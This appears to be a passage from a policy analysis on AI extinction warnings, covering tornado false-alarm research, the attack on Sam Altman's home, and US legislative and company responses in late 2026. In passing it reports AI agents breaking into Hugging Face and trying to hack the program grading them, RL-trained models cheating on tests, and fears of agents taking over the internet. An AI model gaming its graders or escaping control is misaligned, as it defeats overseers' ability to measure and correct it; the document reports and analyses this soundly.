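In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Ten years later, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Casualty figures record what happened, while people in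 surveys may not remember or admit that they ignored a siren. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully adjust for. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but that people forgive far more of them than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested a possible remedy in 2015. Participants played officials deciding whether to salt icy roads. More false alarms made them trust the advice somewhat less, but adding the probability of freezing increased their trust and improved their decisions. This favours giving a probability, as Hubinger did, over giving only a date, as Coxon did.

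A tornado forecaster who is wrong three times out of four is right the fourth time, and people see the wreckage on television. But if Hubinger's extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to credit him. His record, and Coxon's, will therefore depend on smaller predictions, such as Coxon's claim that AI will soon be able to hack anything.

Some people already treat AI warnings as false alarms. In April 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, complained that people had predicted extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". The article that reports his remark, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026), is mostly about forecasts of job losses, including Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei had said this could take up to five years, and less than a year had passed when Lehane spoke.

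### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Lehane had a more serious complaint. A week earlier, a 20-year-old man from Texas had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI and contained a murder threat. Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible", and that when people put such ideas out, "they do have consequences".

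If the reports about the manifesto are right, the man said he acted out of fear of extinction. That is evidence for Lehane's claim, and people who give warnings shouldn't dismiss it. But it doesn't show that a warning caused the attack. Someone willing to throw a firebomb might have found another reason for violence, and Angelo doesn't say whose warnings the man had read. The man can't have been reacting to Coxon, whose thread came five months later.

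The second attack in Angelo's article fits Lehane's argument less well. Someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers". Staying silent about superintelligence would not have prevented this attack. Angelo also quotes people on social media who cheered the attack on Altman, and takes them as a sign of widespread fear, but their comments show only that some people will cheer an attack online.

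Concern about extinction almost never leads to violence. Quinnipiac's 73 percent would be nearly 200 million American adults, and Angelo's article describes one attack by someone who gave extinction as a reason. But when a message reaches that many people, an effect on one in a hundred million is enough to get someone killed. Research on political language suggests the danger is greatest among people who are already aggressive. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as talk of fighting and war, increased support for political violence mainly in this group. He measured attitudes, not attacks, and his messages were not about AI.

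That is a good reason to avoid violent language and condemn attacks plainly, but not to stop describing the danger, which people can do without talking about enemies or battle. Lehane proposed that the industry do a "much better job" of explaining how AI will help people and their families. He criticised extreme optimists as well as the people he calls doomers, so he was not simply asking critics to be quiet. But if merely saying that AI could cause human extinction is irresponsible, his complaint also applies to Altman, who signed a statement about that risk in May 2023.

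## What legislators and companies did after the September 2026 warnings

Three months after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Congress had not passed a law on superintelligence. Dozens of politicians had called for new rules, President Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with six companies, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed ways to slow AI development. Judging by research on earlier surges of news, a warning like Coxon's is much more likely to lead to a lot of talk than to a law.

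### What earlier media storms did in Congress

Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared 31,034 front-page stories in The New York Times with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They sorted both by domestic policy topic and tested whether a topic's share of the front page over three months predicted its share of hearings the following month. They defined a media storm as coverage that grew by at least 150 percent in a week, took up a fifth of the front page and lasted a week or more. Sixty-one domestic media storms qualified, including coverage of the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

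Without a media storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage for a subject was associated with a rise of about 0.26 points in its share of hearings. The figure was about 0.39 when one of the three months included a storm and about 0.53 when two did. Walgrave and colleagues think committees ignore small changes in the news because their schedules are full, but that when coverage surges, politicians see their rivals taking up the subject and hurry to join them.

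By the paper's own figures, a storm predicts extra hearings only when the topic takes up a large share of the front page. In the same calculation, each month with a storm lowers a topic's predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points. The steeper response makes up for this only if the topic fills about 18 percent of the front page over the whole three months (2.40 divided by 0.134), and the average topic filled about 3 percent. The model explains only about 5 percent of the variance in a topic's hearings over time, so a committee's schedule depends mostly on things other than the front page.

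Holding hearings is also one of the easiest things Congress can do. A committee can call one on its own, but a law needs the approval of both chambers and either the president's agreement or enough votes to override a veto.

In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and politicians learn of at about the same time. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

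Coxon's thread fits Birkland's definition poorly, because the only event was someone leaving a job. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits much better, because it did little damage but suggested that a more capable system could do a great deal.

### Congress in September

Senators from both parties responded quickly to the thread. Within a day, Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader response than earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff had received, with comments from lawmakers who rarely say much about AI.

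Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress and Democrat Ruben Gallego called for a bipartisan committee on AI. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, and some Democrats had doubts. One, the top Democrat on a committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the speaker's credibility.

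The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Committees must give a week's public notice of a hearing and usually need several weeks to arrange one, so a House committee could have been very worried about Coxon's warning and still held no hearing before the election. Hearings are therefore a poor test of how much the thread mattered. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders planned to brief colleagues the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

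The proposal with the best chance of becoming law was a Senate draft bill on AI's "catastrophic risks". Cruz said he was working on it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reports that it would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

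Coxon's post may have made senators hurry with a bill that already existed. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", but people close to the negotiations told Semafor that the post was a large part of the motivation. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) therefore overstates the post's role when it credits it with getting three senators onto the same legislation after a decade of hearings and vetoed bills had failed. Any such urgency had faded by early December, when senators were still negotiating, although *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on 10 September that they might introduce a bill as early as the next week.

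### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic proposal. It would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

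Proving that a system exceeds human ability in general would be difficult, so the bill also bans systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. These are easier to test for than superintelligence, but the list could cover far more systems than its sponsors intend. Chatbots can already deceive people, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the department defined deception.

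Sanders told reporters that letting the companies build more advanced systems would be irresponsible if their leaders "acknowledge they are losing control". Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal capacity that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". They went further than Coxon, who had raised the idea of a temporary ban without backing any particular law.

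Cappelletti gives the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Even some AI safety campaigners had reservations about it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Britain and the White House

Two British politicians also responded within about 48 hours of the thread. Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and that a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, but names neither politician. These were calls by individuals, not government proposals.

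Trump opposed that kind of control. He had largely dismissed concern about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". The next day, as Sanders unveiled his bill, technology executives were urging the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

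A week later, Trump brought the companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*" and interprets the accord as a response to the summer's safety failures.

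Trump also signed an executive order that day requiring the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The order is binding on federal agencies, unlike the accord, but it changes only what they call the technology.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House took one step towards international cooperation by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop the two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

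### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but should not stop. He proposes three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments;
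- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over the whole internet. He does not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

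He also explains that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them. Studying them to prepare for today's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Many people connected Amodei's essay to the thread because it came out so soon afterward. The blogger Trent (2026) remarks in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the "timing was not subtle" and argues that talk of existential risk is Anthropic's marketing. But Amodei's stated reasons had existed for weeks, so the thread may have affected when he published more than what he proposed.

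A more serious objection is that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown, because if every company slowed down together, the leader would stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies might want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, instead called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and accused him of an "alarmist approach" before the share sale, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*.

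These motives don't make the plan wrong, but they are good reasons to prefer the parts that outsiders can check. In October, Anthropic carried out part of the first step by giving six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on the Monday after the essay. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) links the fall to industry leaders' calls to slow down, which suggests investors thought the companies might be serious.

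In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and would control the pace of progress more generally. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

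### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

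OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a developer would have to prove that its model is safe once the model's perplexity fell below the limit.

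Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success.

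Kaplan's last point is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Models trained this way also sometimes learn to cheat on the test instead of doing the task. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the program grading them.

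Still, the two companies had begun to argue in public about which number to limit, and governments had not. Nobody has agreed to a limit yet, and Altman, Brockman and Kaplan all work for companies that a limit would restrict. Outsiders would also need a way to measure the number themselves.

### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

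The companies can't easily dismiss those warnings as ignorant. Anthropic also told investors, in a leaked share prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a warning of possible harm is weaker evidence than proof of actual harm, and California law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice. A judge might also decide that halting a whole industry is a job for Congress.

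Even if the lawsuit fails, it could mean the public learns less about the danger from the people who know the technology best. If plaintiffs can use an executive's candid statements against the company, its lawyers will probably advise executives to say less.

### What actually binds anyone

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it would do | Status in early December | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
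| September | Senate draft | Require reasonable precautions and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation | "Catastrophic risks" |
| 12 September | Amodei's plan | Admit outside evaluators, then agree on limits | Evaluators have started at Anthropic; no agreed limits | Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 September | Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Not passed | Industry leaders' fear of losing control |
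| 29 September | White House accord | Add internal controls and outside audits | Signed, but voluntary | The summer's incidents, in Basu's view |
| 12 November | Nonprofits' lawsuit | Block further development by court order | Undecided | Company leaders' warnings |
| 30 November | OpenAI's limits | Require proof of safeguards before AI passes each limit | Proposed | Loss of human control |

None of these steps legally requires a company to do anything yet. The most concrete change is the presence of evaluators at Anthropic, which invited them.

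### How much was due to the thread?

The US government was already paying attention to the dangers of AI before the September warnings. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by the start of August, according to Semafor.

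Many of the ideas legislators promoted in September, including Thune's bill, were older than the thread too. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, again promoted an existing bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Birkland found the same pattern with oil spills, which people used to promote laws they had wanted for years.

The Hugging Face break-in probably did more than the thread to shape what people proposed. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, and legislators could point to it as an actual failure. But the thread is the obvious reason so many of them spoke on 9 and 10 September, because news of the break-in had come out several weeks earlier.

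The midterm elections gave politicians a reason to talk about AI, but also gave Congress a reason to leave Washington. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) describes lawmakers as desperate to set up guardrails before the vote. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, which let them campaign on the issue without first agreeing on a bill.

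Data centres had a clearer effect in the House. When Johnson had only a few days for legislation, he prioritised AI's power supply over the risk that AI could kill everyone. Voters had been complaining about electricity prices for months, and legislators could vote on a bill about data centres without deciding whether Coxon was right. Anger over data centres may therefore have made politicians more willing to criticise AI companies and given them something easier to regulate.

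The thread probably led many politicians who were nearly ready to make statements to do so sooner, and prompted statements from some people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. There is much less evidence that it changed what any law would require.

### What climate policy suggests

Governments have had official assessments of climate change since 1990, a treaty since 1992 and an agreed temperature goal since 2015. They have held annual conferences and made thousands of promises, but warming is still about to pass 1.5°C.

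Governments took 27 years to get from founding the IPCC to signing the Paris Agreement, but climate efforts have done some good. Around the time of the agreement, the UN's environment agency expected the policies then in place to lead to more than 3°C of warming by 2100, and it now expects 2.6°C. Slow policy can still limit the damage from warming, but it would help much less with superintelligence if Coxon is right that superintelligence could escape human control within a few years.

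The White House accord also resembles the Paris Agreement in relying on public pressure. Paris requires countries to set emissions targets and report on them, but not to meet them. Anyone can compare a country's emissions with its target, but the public has less to judge companies by under the accord because it sets them no numerical targets.

### Had interest faded by December?

Twelve weeks is too short to test Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public alarm eventually fades, but official interest had not disappeared by late November.

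On 24 November, Axios reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic had described growing doubts about whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that senators responded within a day or so. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders again demanded a pause. Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, which suggests that people in Congress were proposing a delay.

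This burst of attention had a new cause, so it doesn't show that Coxon's thread had held politicians' interest for eleven weeks. The four senators Mills quotes are three Democrats and Sanders, an independent who votes with them, whereas in September Cruz and several other Republicans had joined in. Her article is about Democrats, so it can't show that Republicans had lost interest. But she sees the issue becoming more important to Democratic leaders as they look towards the 2028 presidential election, and a safety law would be harder to get through Congress if the issue belonged to one party.

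Meanwhile, the companies kept making news. Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply appeared between November and 4 December, and on 2 December Mowshowitz (2026) was still going through Amodei's principles one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Only a count of newspaper articles could show whether coverage of the danger had fallen since September.
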